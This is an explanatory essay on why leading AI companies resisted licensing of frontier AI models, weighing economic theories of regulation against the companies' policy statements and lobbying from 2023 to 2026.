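# Why leading AI companies opposed licensing that economic theory says would protect them

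## Why opposition to licensing looks puzzling

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority, or a body it empowers, gives permission. Governments license doctors, banks, airlines, power stations and the sale of medicines. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some company executives have argued over whether to license the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models too. The worry is that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or might escape its developer's control. The rule would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta.

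On a simple view of their interests, these companies should have wanted licensing because they are incumbents, firms already established in a market. A newcomer that needs a licence has to pay for tests and lawyers before it has earned anything, and it has to stay out of the market while it waits. Economists call this an entry barrier, a cost or prohibition that affects only newcomers or that established firms can bear more easily. In a hypothetical case where permission to release a model cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend a thousandth of it on permission, and a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The economist George Stigler built a general theory on the expectation that established firms welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

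Yet most of the leading AI developers resisted licensing from 2024 until early 2026. Several of them began asking for mandatory tests only in mid-2026, and some also asked for the government to have the power to stop a release.

Advocates of licensing also recognise that it can create a barrier to entry. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the case for licensing frontier models, but they accept that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and suggest subsidies to reduce compliance costs for smaller organisations. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, writing for themselves rather than their employers. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, favoured considering licences in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), but likewise warned that overbroad restrictions could lock in the dominance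 of a handful of companies.

The leading developers also have reason to want protection. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which already keeps most firms out, but rivals can catch up quickly once one company has shown how to do it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. One might expect a company with so short a lead to value a legal barrier highly, at least if the barrier also kept out foreign models.

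### Which rules require permission

Much of what politicians propose for AI is not licensing, so a company can oppose a safety bill, or ask for one, without taking a position on licences. A useful test for licensing is whether the developer has to wait if the authority does nothing, since lighter rules would let it go ahead.

A developer that must register tells a government office that it exists, or that it is training a large model, and then carries on. A developer under a disclosure rule publishes or hands over information such as a safety plan, test results or an accident report. In an audit, outsiders check the company against a standard and record what they find. Anderljung and colleagues group reporting, disclosure and audits as ways for regulators to see what developers are doing. A regulator who learns something alarming this way still needs some other power to keep the model off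 the market.

Under liability, the developer releases the model first, and the victims or a public prosecutor can sue if it does harm. Smith traces support for licensing partly to the fear that some AI harms would be too severe to leave to lawsuits.

California's SB 1047, the most prominent American attempt to regulate frontier models before 2025, combined disclosure with liability. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Such a cutoff, whether in computing power, revenue or capability, is called a coverage threshold, and a rule applies only to developers or models above it. Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have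 owed a duty of reasonable care, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if a breach led to such a harm. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Because it would not have required a licence, companies that lobbied against it were not, strictly speaking, opposing licensing.

A government power to block releases comes closer to licensing and is easily mistaken for it, but it lets developers release a model unless the government acts, whereas licensing requires them to get approval first. The law firm summary Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes such a power in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of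 death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The line between a voluntary step and a licence can blur in practice. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order expressly denies any authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Four months later, the commentator Adam Conner described the resulting arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an article. The administration had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The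 Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covered among the things outsiders did not know. Whether a voluntary step works as a licence depends on what happens to a company that skips it, which the wording of an order cannot determine.

### What the permission is for

A medical licence covers a person, so a doctor who holds one can treat thousands of patients without asking the licensing board about each of them. A drug approval covers a single product. In the American process described in *Certified Safe* (2024), the manufacturer studies a compound's dosing and toxicity, runs several phases of clinical trials on thousands of patients, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers take six to ten months to decide. The manufacturer repeats this process for each new drug, however many it already has approved.

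AI licensing could follow either pattern. A government could license the company, as it licenses a bank, or it could require model approval, meaning a licence for each new AI model before the developer trains or releases it. Anderljung and colleagues note that a regulator could license either "the activity or the entity". An established developer would probably obtain a company licence once and keep it by following the rules, while newcomers struggled to get theirs. Model approval would hold newcomers back too, but the established developer would also need approval for every new model, and the regulator could refuse each time. Opposition to licensing looks most puzzling to someone thinking of medical licences, but the more detailed proposals for AI have tended to resemble drug approval.

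They also differ in timing. Approval before release, as with drugs, leaves the developer free to build whatever it likes in private. Approval before training is less common in other industries, but Anderljung and colleagues give the example of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. The argument for requiring approval this early is that an AI model can do damage before its release, if thieves copy the model file or the developer uses the model internally.

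*Certified Safe* proposes a detailed scheme covering both training and release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above some large amount of computing power would first apply for a training authorisation. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would grow and show that its security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would write requirements for that particular model, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release on stated conditions.

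Smith adds that a government could also require a licence for the data centre. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. OpenAI's permission to train there would therefore depend on Microsoft's licence.

### Who the incumbents are

Established AI firms make money in different ways, so the same licence would help some and hurt others. OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly closed developers, which keep their models on their own or rented machines and sell access. A closed developer could bear the cost of a licence that required it to monitor users after release.

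Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run them. Meta did this with its Llama series. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot monitor how people use it or recall it. Smith's list of possible licence conditions includes such monitoring, and an approval rule that required it could amount to a ban on open release. An open-weight developer might well oppose that rule even if it were large and established.

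Licensing would also affect the companies that supply AI developers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power through the cloud, so a licence for data centres would apply to them directly. Nvidia sells chips to start-ups as well as the leading laboratories, so a rule that reduced the number of developers would probably lose it business. Suppliers and developers can each favour rules that hurt the other. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced American technology such as Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

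Several companies fill more than one of these roles. Google trains closed models, rents out computing power and, in July 2026, joined a statement endorsing open-weight models. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that they differed widely. For instance, Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed licences for both models and data centres, while Meta rejected review before release altogether.

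### When the companies resisted, and what is left to explain

As the Microsoft blueprint shows, the companies did not oppose licensing at first. *Certified Safe* names Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the public supporters of approval regulation, based on their 2023 submissions to the Senate. Anthropic kept calling for some regulation even after resistance emerged. OpenAI's change of course is easier to document. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the company's September 2026 request for binding rules as a reversal, and reports that it had earlier lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorsed. That is evidence about regulation in general more than about licences, as is much of what people cite as opposition to licensing.

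In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that included a government power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company's requests included evaluation gates before deployment. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy agenda did not address whether the government's testing body should be able to halt a release. Without that power, the gates would be mandatory tests rather than a form of licensing. Amodei went further in November and asked Congress to let the government stop training as well as releases.

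One question is whether the companies meant their objections. People tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. If licensing would have protected the leading developers, their warnings about it are somewhat more credible, including Meta's claim that delaying a model's release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. But if a licence would have cost them more than the protection was worth, cynical and sincere companies would have lobbied in the same way, so the lobbying alone is not evidence of sincerity.

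Critics accuse the AI companies that now ask for rules of regulatory capture, meaning regulation made or run for the benefit of the regulated industry at the public's expense. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made this accusation against Amodei's November plan. In an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and that the makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei had expected the charge. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists "regulatory capture" among the accusations Anthropic had already faced for supporting regulation.

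The companies' earlier record complicates Sacks's charge. If safety rules are such a good way to shut out competitors, the companies that fought them until 2026 passed up that advantage for years, and anyone who accuses them of capture has to explain what changed. Companies can also have both commercial motives and real fears. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the companies' safety views were "very genuinely held", and in the same interview pointed to how vulnerable they were to cheaper rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle called coalitions that mix the two motives "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and churchgoers who both gained when the law closed bars on Sundays.

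## What economic theories of regulation predict, and when

The expectation that leading AI developers should want licensing comes from economists who, in the 1970s and 1980s, studied who gains from regulation. Their answers are more conditional than the popular claim that big firms favor regulation. They disagreed about how much an industry can get from government, and they identified cases where a protective rule costs an established firm more than the firm gains from it.

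### Stigler's argument

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler wondered why the US oil industry, which benefited from import quotas, had not asked for cash instead. The quotas raised petroleum prices and cost Americans about $5 billion a year, but by his figures the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, but a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well and left the proceeds with the Treasury. Stigler argued that a subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing refiners would have had to share the money with them.

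In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them rare.

Stigler described four ways an industry can use the state's power to force people to do things. An industry can ask for money, as airlines did when they collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. It can ask for restrictions on substitutes, as butter producers wanted for margarine. It can ask the government to fix prices. Or it can ask for control over who enters the market, which a licence provides. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power would seek this control.

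Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a single new long-distance carrier start up since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power to insure new banks to cut entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they hauled grew enormously.

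Keeping newcomers out does not guarantee high profits, however. A trucking company with a licence can buy more trucks, so licence holders can keep undercutting one another until they earn only an ordinary return. Stigler argued that truckers therefore needed the government to control prices too. Licensing AI developers would not guarantee high profits either, unless it also restrained competition among licence holders.

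A democracy may grant such favours because the industries that benefit have more reason to act than the voters who pay. Voters choose representatives every few years on a whole bundle of issues, and studying one policy closely is rarely worth their time. The oil quotas cost the average American roughly $25 a year, too little to organise a campaign over, while refiners had a great deal of money at stake. A legislator who denies ten large industries their favours will face ten determined opponents at the next election, and the voters whose money he saved will hardly know about it. Political parties also need money and campaign workers, which an industry can supply.

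Lobbying is hard for an industry to organise because a firm that contributes nothing still benefits from the resulting rule. Stigler conjectured that this problem is smaller in industries with few firms, which should therefore be able to spend more on winning legislation. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, pointed out that highly concentrated industries seemed less likely to obtain favourable regulation than industries with many firms, such as farming. He suggested that a handful of large firms can often restrain competition without the government's help. Carmakers, for example, had failed to win protective rules or stop safety and emission standards, although Posner considered the example ambiguous. With so few frontier developers, AI is more like the car industry than farming. That makes the companies easy to organise, but it does not show that they have much use for a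 licence.

### Stigler's evidence

Stigler tested his theory on truck weights and occupational licensing. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun taking freight from the railroads, mainly on shorter journeys. Stigler expected tight limits where railroad hauls were short, because the railroads had the most to lose there. He expected looser limits where farmers, a powerful lobby, owned many trucks, and where the roads could bear heavy loads.

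For four-wheel trucks, all three patterns appeared in the data and together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. Some rules clearly favored the railroads. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, while a truck that served two or more, and so competed with trains, could carry only 7,000.

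Carrigan and Coglianese explain in their reassessment, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, that the statistical pattern is harder to interpret. States with long railroad hauls may have had thinly spread populations. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people in such places, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen similar limits.

The test on licensing gave weaker results. Stigler looked at when each state began to license eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and veterinarians. He predicted that a state would license an occupation earlier if its members made up a larger share of the workforce, which gives them more votes, and if more of them lived in large cities, which makes them easier to organise. Of his 22 estimates, nine were statistically significant, and all nine matched his predictions. Some of the other 13 went in the opposite direction.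 Stigler called the results "not robust" and attributed this partly to crude data. For example, he had to use 1930 figures for barbers, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. Members of the licensed professions earned more, about $8,700 a year against $5,800, and less often worked for businesses, which have reason to oppose licensing because they would pay the higher wages. He took this as modest support for his theory. But licensing might also protect customers who cannot judge a doctor or dentist for themselves. If so, Carrigan and Coglianese note, a government acting for the public would also license an occupation first where it had the most practitioners and customers. Stigler's data therefore fit both his theory and the public-interest theory he wanted to replace.

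Later events also fit his theory poorly. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which removed several of the entry barriers he had used as examples. Congress also passed consumer and environmental laws that industry opposed. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that his claim about what happens "as a rule" was too strong, though they add that he did not think every large industry gets what it wants. Writers on regulatory capture routinely cite his article, although he never used that phrase in it.

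Posner complained that Stigler's theory was so flexible that almost any outcome could be made to fit it. An industry's success in obtaining protection counts as confirmation, and its failure can be explained by a lack of political strength or need. For the same reason, the AI companies' resistance to licensing does not refute Stigler. But it raises the question of whether licensing would have protected them, and to answer that, his theory needs more detail about when a rule is worth having for an industry.

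### Why winners get less than they want

Stigler recognised that an industry cannot order regulation to its exact taste, and he gave three reasons.

Small firms gain influence when the government regulates an industry. In an ordinary market, a firm's influence depends on how much it sells, but politicians also respond to the number of firms and where they are. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 percent. The largest refiners got only about three-quarters of what an earlier voluntary scheme had allowed them. An industry can therefore win a valuable barrier, and its largest firms can still do worse than before.

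Procedure also brings delay. Officials have to hold reviews and follow legal safeguards, and the regulated firms bear much of the cost. Stigler cited Robert Gerwig's study of natural gas, which needed federal review if a company sold it across state lines. That gas cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative burden, including the delay.

The third reason is that regulation lets outsiders influence the industry's decisions. Broadcasters would have earned most by putting television channels where the most viewers lived, but the government spread channels out to serve smaller communities. Railroads that wanted to close unprofitable lines had to contend with the towns along them. An AI developer that accepted a licence would likewise give groups such as rival firms, unions and safety campaigners an official place to object.

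Stigler treated these as deductions from the industry's gains. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, argued that the influence of outsiders belonged at the centre of the theory. He imagined a regulator, or the politician behind one, who wants the largest possible majority:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number in the favoured group. The probability that a member of that group gives support, net of opposition, is f, and the probability that someone outside it opposes is h. Giving the favoured group more money raises f, but taking that money from everyone else raises h. Peltzman assumed that each further increase in the burden provokes more opposition than the last.

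As an invented example, suppose a price increase of t brings the industry t × (100 − t) from each customer, where the second factor shrinks because people buy less as the price rises. The industry would like t to be 50, which brings in the maximum of 2,500. Going from 40 to 41 brings in an extra 19, but going from 49 to 50 brings in only 1. The regulator stops before 50 because the last increases win almost no additional gratitude from the industry and still anger customers a little more each time.

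It follows that an industry gets less from the government than it would from a well-run private cartel (an agreement among firms to keep prices high), even if the industry is the only group that benefits and lobbying costs it nothing. The size of the shortfall depends on how strongly customers react to the higher price. If they never noticed it, the regulator could give the industry nearly everything it wanted.

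Peltzman also showed that a regulator has reason to treat firms in the same industry differently. Firms differ in their wealth and in how they respond to a tax, so a rule that helps most producers may take money from some of them. A large firm therefore cannot assume that it will gain whenever its industry does.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and existing plants

Stigler and Peltzman said little about the public arguments for regulation. Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists filled that gap. It grew out of his experience reviewing proposed rules for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body he joined in 1976. He writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he expected to save businesses from needless expense, but some of their representatives were afraid he would succeed.

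He concluded that companies and workers want protection from competition, from technological change and from losses, and that a costly rule can provide it. Regulators have their own reasons to go along. Simple, uniform rules are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes, so regulators prefer them even if a more flexible rule would do the job more cheaply.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that a durable rule needs both "Baptists", who make a moral case that gives politicians a respectable reason to act, and "bootleggers", who profit from the rule and help fund the political effort. The two groups agree only up to a point. Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition without any drop in drinking. It is therefore necessary to look at a rule's details to see who is behind it.

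An established producer cares most about whether a rule treats its existing plants more gently than new ones. Grandfathering means exempting existing firms or products from a new requirement. Yandle counted grandfather clauses and stricter standards for new plants among the clues that bootleggers and Baptists are at work, because such rules give existing producers an advantage much like a cartel's. He was describing what profit-seekers want, not recommending the rules.

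His main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act. It required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes pollution from smoke, even if the station burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States did too, because new power stations could no longer avoid the expense by buying cleaner coal from the West.

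Yandle observed in 1983 that technology can make a protected business obsolete and leave the firm stuck with rules it once valued. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had helped to invent the microwave, computer and satellite technology that outgrew its wires, but regulation kept it out of the resulting markets. An incumbent in a fast-moving industry has to consider how a rule will restrict it later, as well as which competitors the rule keeps out today.

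### When a costly rule pays for itself

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl stopped logging on more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Yandle cites. But lumber prices rose so sharply that the company's quarterly profit went up 81 percent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million.

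Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. They modelled a market with one large firm and many small rivals. Each small rival keeps producing until one more unit would cost it as much as the market price. The large firm supplies whatever demand the others leave, and it chooses its output with that in mind. Its profit is

(price − average cost) × output.

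Suppose a new rule raises both the market price and the large firm's average cost. If the firm keeps its output unchanged, its profit per unit changes by the rise in price minus the rise in average cost. The firm therefore gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost at its original output.

An incumbent that sells 100 units at $20 each, with a cost of $15 per unit, earns $500. If a licensing rule raises the price by $3 and the incumbent's average cost by $2, the firm makes $1 more on each unit and earns $100 more in total. If the rule instead raises its average cost by $4, the firm makes $1 less on each unit and earns $100 less. The price increase is the same in both cases, so whether the incumbent should lobby for or against the rule depends on how much the rule adds to its own costs.

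The price rises by $3 because the rule makes the small rivals supply less. Suppose that for each $1 increase in price, customers buy 10 fewer units and the rivals together offer 10 more. The rule adds $6 to each rival's cost of making one more unit, so the rivals offer 60 fewer units at any given price. If the incumbent still sells 100 units, there is a shortage of 60 at the old price. Each $1 increase in price reduces the shortage by 20 units, so the price rises by $3, half of the increase in the rivals' costs.

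The answer changes if customers can switch to a similar product that the rule does not cover. If they would therefore buy 50 fewer units for each dollar added to the price, each dollar now removes 60 units of the shortage, and the price rises by only $1. Even the incumbent whose costs rose by just $2 loses $100.

A firm that meets Salop and Scheffman's condition is guaranteed to gain, but one that fails it may still gain by changing its output. In the $3 case, a licence that costs the incumbent a flat $340 would add $3.40 per unit at 100 units, more than the price rise. But a flat fee does not raise the cost of producing additional units, and the rivals are now weaker, so the incumbent can charge $21.50 and sell 130 units. That leaves it $505 after the fee, up from $500 before the licence.

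Much of what a developer would spend on a licence, such as the cost of tests and lawyers, is fixed. That helps a large incumbent, but it also weakens the effect on rivals, because a fixed cost does not change what a rival spends to make one more unit. Rivals that stay in the market will therefore produce as much as before. The price rises only if the cost drives some of them out or discourages others from entering. Salop and Scheffman allow for both possibilities.

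In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman wrote that the condition is more likely to hold when the rule greatly reduces rivals' supply but adds little to the incumbent's average cost. It is also more likely to hold when customers do not buy much less as the price rises and rivals cannot easily expand. Salop and Scheffman warned that the side effects are hard to predict, because rivals' profits can rise along with the price, and in some cases the price can fall.

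Applied to regulation, their analysis also makes the generous assumption that the firm completely controls how strict the rule is. Peltzman's work suggests that no firm does, because a regulator who wants political support has to listen to the people who would pay. A company deciding whether to support a licence therefore has to guess how the regulator will run it.

### When licensing protects an incumbent

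Taken together, these theories suggest four conditions under which an established firm should welcome a licence:

- The rule covers the firm's rivals. Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only one part of a market. If managers in one state organised to raise their pay, for example, employers would hire from other states. He found that professions with a national market, such as engineers, accountants and college teachers, had no licensing or only partial licensing, which at that time was mostly the business of individual states. Some competitors are beyond any regulator's reach, as bus companies find when people share their cars. Foreign developers and open-weight models raise the same problem for AI.

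- The rule adds little to the firm's own costs. Large firms usually have the advantage here. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) reports that where stronger political checks and balances appeared to reduce regulatory burdens, the entry of small firms rose disproportionately. The evidence is indirect, since it infers the cost of regulation from the pattern of entry. Being cheaper to regulate than one's rivals is not strictly necessary, either. Salop and Scheffman showed that in an industry already closed to newcomers, a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can still increase profits, provided customers have little choice but to pay.

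- The rule exempts the firm's existing products. When the federal government began to license interstate trucking in the 1930s, it let truckers already on the road apply under a grandfather clause. By October 1936 it had received more than 82,000 of these applications and fewer than 1,700 from newcomers. The exemption is worth most when the exempted product lasts a long time. A trucking route can earn money for decades, but an exemption for an AI model loses its value once a better model replaces it.

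- The regulator is friendly, or at least predictable. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for making little distinction between the legislators who pass a law and the officials who apply it, and a company can win over the legislators without winning over the officials. A regulator might still favour established firms without being in anyone's pocket, for instance by inspecting them less often because they have a good record. If a firm cannot count on favour, it can at least plan for a strict regulator whose decisions it can foresee. It is much harder to plan around one that may delay or refuse a product for reasons nobody can anticipate.

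The conditions do not all have to hold to the same degree. A firm with very low compliance costs may not need an exemption for its existing products, and a generous exemption can make up for a slow regulator, at least for a while. Incomplete coverage is harder to make up for, because if customers can easily switch to a supplier outside the rule, the price will not rise and any compliance cost will leave the incumbent worse off.

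## What AI companies have said and done about licensing since 2023

No government has offered AI companies quite the licence that economists had in mind, one that binds a firm's rivals, costs the firm little and exempts its existing products. Since 2023 the companies have responded to various proposals, many of which would have let a developer release a model without anyone's approval. The most important difference between these proposals is whether the government could have kept a model off the market.

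### 2023: OpenAI and Microsoft propose licences

OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself, was among the first to ask for licensing. On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of more powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). According to Axios, he wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences. This would be stricter than a single check at the start, because the agency could still act if a danger came to light after release.

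Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published its blueprint shortly afterwards. It wanted a new agency to license only "highly capable" models, and admitted that defining them would be one of the first difficulties. In principle the definition would depend on a model's capabilities or risks, but nobody yet had a reliable way to measure these, so Microsoft suggested using the computing power needed to train the model as a stand-in. Experts told Axios that this was a faulty measure, because models that take more computing power are not necessarily more dangerous.

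A threshold like Microsoft's would exempt most start-ups until they came close to the frontier. It might have protected OpenAI and Microsoft from a well-funded challenger, but not from the many small firms selling cheaper, less capable models.

Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies that already knew the industries they regulated. IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" to the long chain of companies that build and use AI. At the May hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, had asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under that approach, a medical regulator might have to approve a diagnostic tool, for example, but the general-purpose model underneath it would not need approval.

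Meta had not yet taken a position on licensing, although it was preparing to offer its open-weight LLaMA model for commercial use. Others saw licensing as a danger to open models. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, said that his company could describe a model's limitations but could not know how the wider community would use it. He was hesitant about a licence that let a handful of firms continue advanced research while shutting out everyone else.

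Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were discussing a licensing framework at the time, and both said that smaller firms had to be able to comply. Hawley told Axios that a regime only the biggest companies could manage would "defeat the purpose". A company that wanted licensing to protect it from competitors would therefore have needed the support of senators who were trying to avoid that.

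Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, expected the companies' enthusiasm to fade. He worried that once legislators wrote specific bills, the companies would find fault with each one, as they had with social media bills.

OpenAI was already lobbying against a version of the EU's AI Act that would have classed its GPT models as "high risk", a category that carries strict legal duties. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no agency's permission, so the status is not the same as a licence. The lobbying therefore did not contradict what Altman had asked for in Washington, but OpenAI was resisting a detailed rule while proposing a general one.

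### 2024 to early 2026: resistance to lighter rules

California's SB 1047 is a useful test of what the companies objected to, because it would have let covered developers release models without prior approval.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, the company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators adopted some of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

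The companies' opposition to SB 1047 went beyond an objection to waiting for permission, which alone would have given them little reason to fight the bill. Their opposition is also weak evidence of what they thought of licences, at least in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI's argument that states are the wrong regulators does not count against a federal licensing agency.

Amodei had different reservations. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But the company did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written too early might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

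He says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy fairly easily, but changing a law is much harder. He cites this as the reason for his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

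That argument is stronger against a licence with fixed conditions than against the kind *Certified Safe* proposed, in which the regulator writes new conditions for each model. It also marks a change from 2023, when *Certified Safe* counted Amodei among the supporters of approval regulation.

Anthropic settled on transparency laws, which would make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, but would not require them to get a licence. Amodei hoped this evidence would later help legislators write more precise rules. In 2025 and early 2026 the company supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, and it also asked for a federal transparency standard.

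#### Altman's "disastrous" answer

After President Trump returned to office in 2025, the large AI companies talked less about danger. Axios (2025) described them as shifting from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. That March, Lehane told Axios that it was time to speed up AI policy for the Trump era.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, had compared SB 1047 to a California motor vehicle office for registering AI models. He asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the version Lima-Strong (2025) published in *Transcript*. He began to explain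 by saying that AI systems depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that nobody could succeed without all three.

Critics and journalists often quote Altman's answer to Cruz as a rejection of licensing, and it comes close to being one. In Lima-Strong's summary, Altman objected to proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That is broader than Cruz's question about government approval, because a developer can vet its own model without it. Cruz's question also included the word "heavy-handed", and a person could agree that such a process would be disastrous while favouring a lighter one.

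Altman did not suggest a lighter one, however. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and told Cruz that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

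Altman's written statement to the committee, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), does not discuss licensing or prior approval. It covers the benefits of AI, falling costs and the need for more data centres. The word "disastrous" was therefore his reply to one leading question, not a position OpenAI had set out in advance, but it was still far from what he had told the Senate two years earlier.

Microsoft had also shifted its position. Its president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman, and Lima-Strong describes all four witnesses as urging a hands-off approach. Smith supported standards, but said the industry took them to NIST to be adopted and that they did not necessarily begin there.

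#### State laws and federal pre-emption

The companies also argued about which government should make the rules. Under federal pre-emption, a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. In late 2025 OpenAI wrote that AI at roughly the level then available should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and not a "50-state patchwork". It said this was the right policy if AI turned out to be like earlier technologies, and treated superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a separate case.

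OpenAI said it wanted federal legislation instead of state rules, according to NDTV. But Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, so blocking state rules would have left developers with few binding duties until it did. A company could sincerely prefer one national rule and still benefit from having none, so OpenAI's stated preference does not show whether it wanted a federal law or no law.

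OpenAI's proposals began to change in spring 2026. In April it suggested that the government prepare playbooks for containing dangerous AI systems after release and create a way for companies to report safety incidents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Both dealt with models already in use, so neither would have delayed a model's release.

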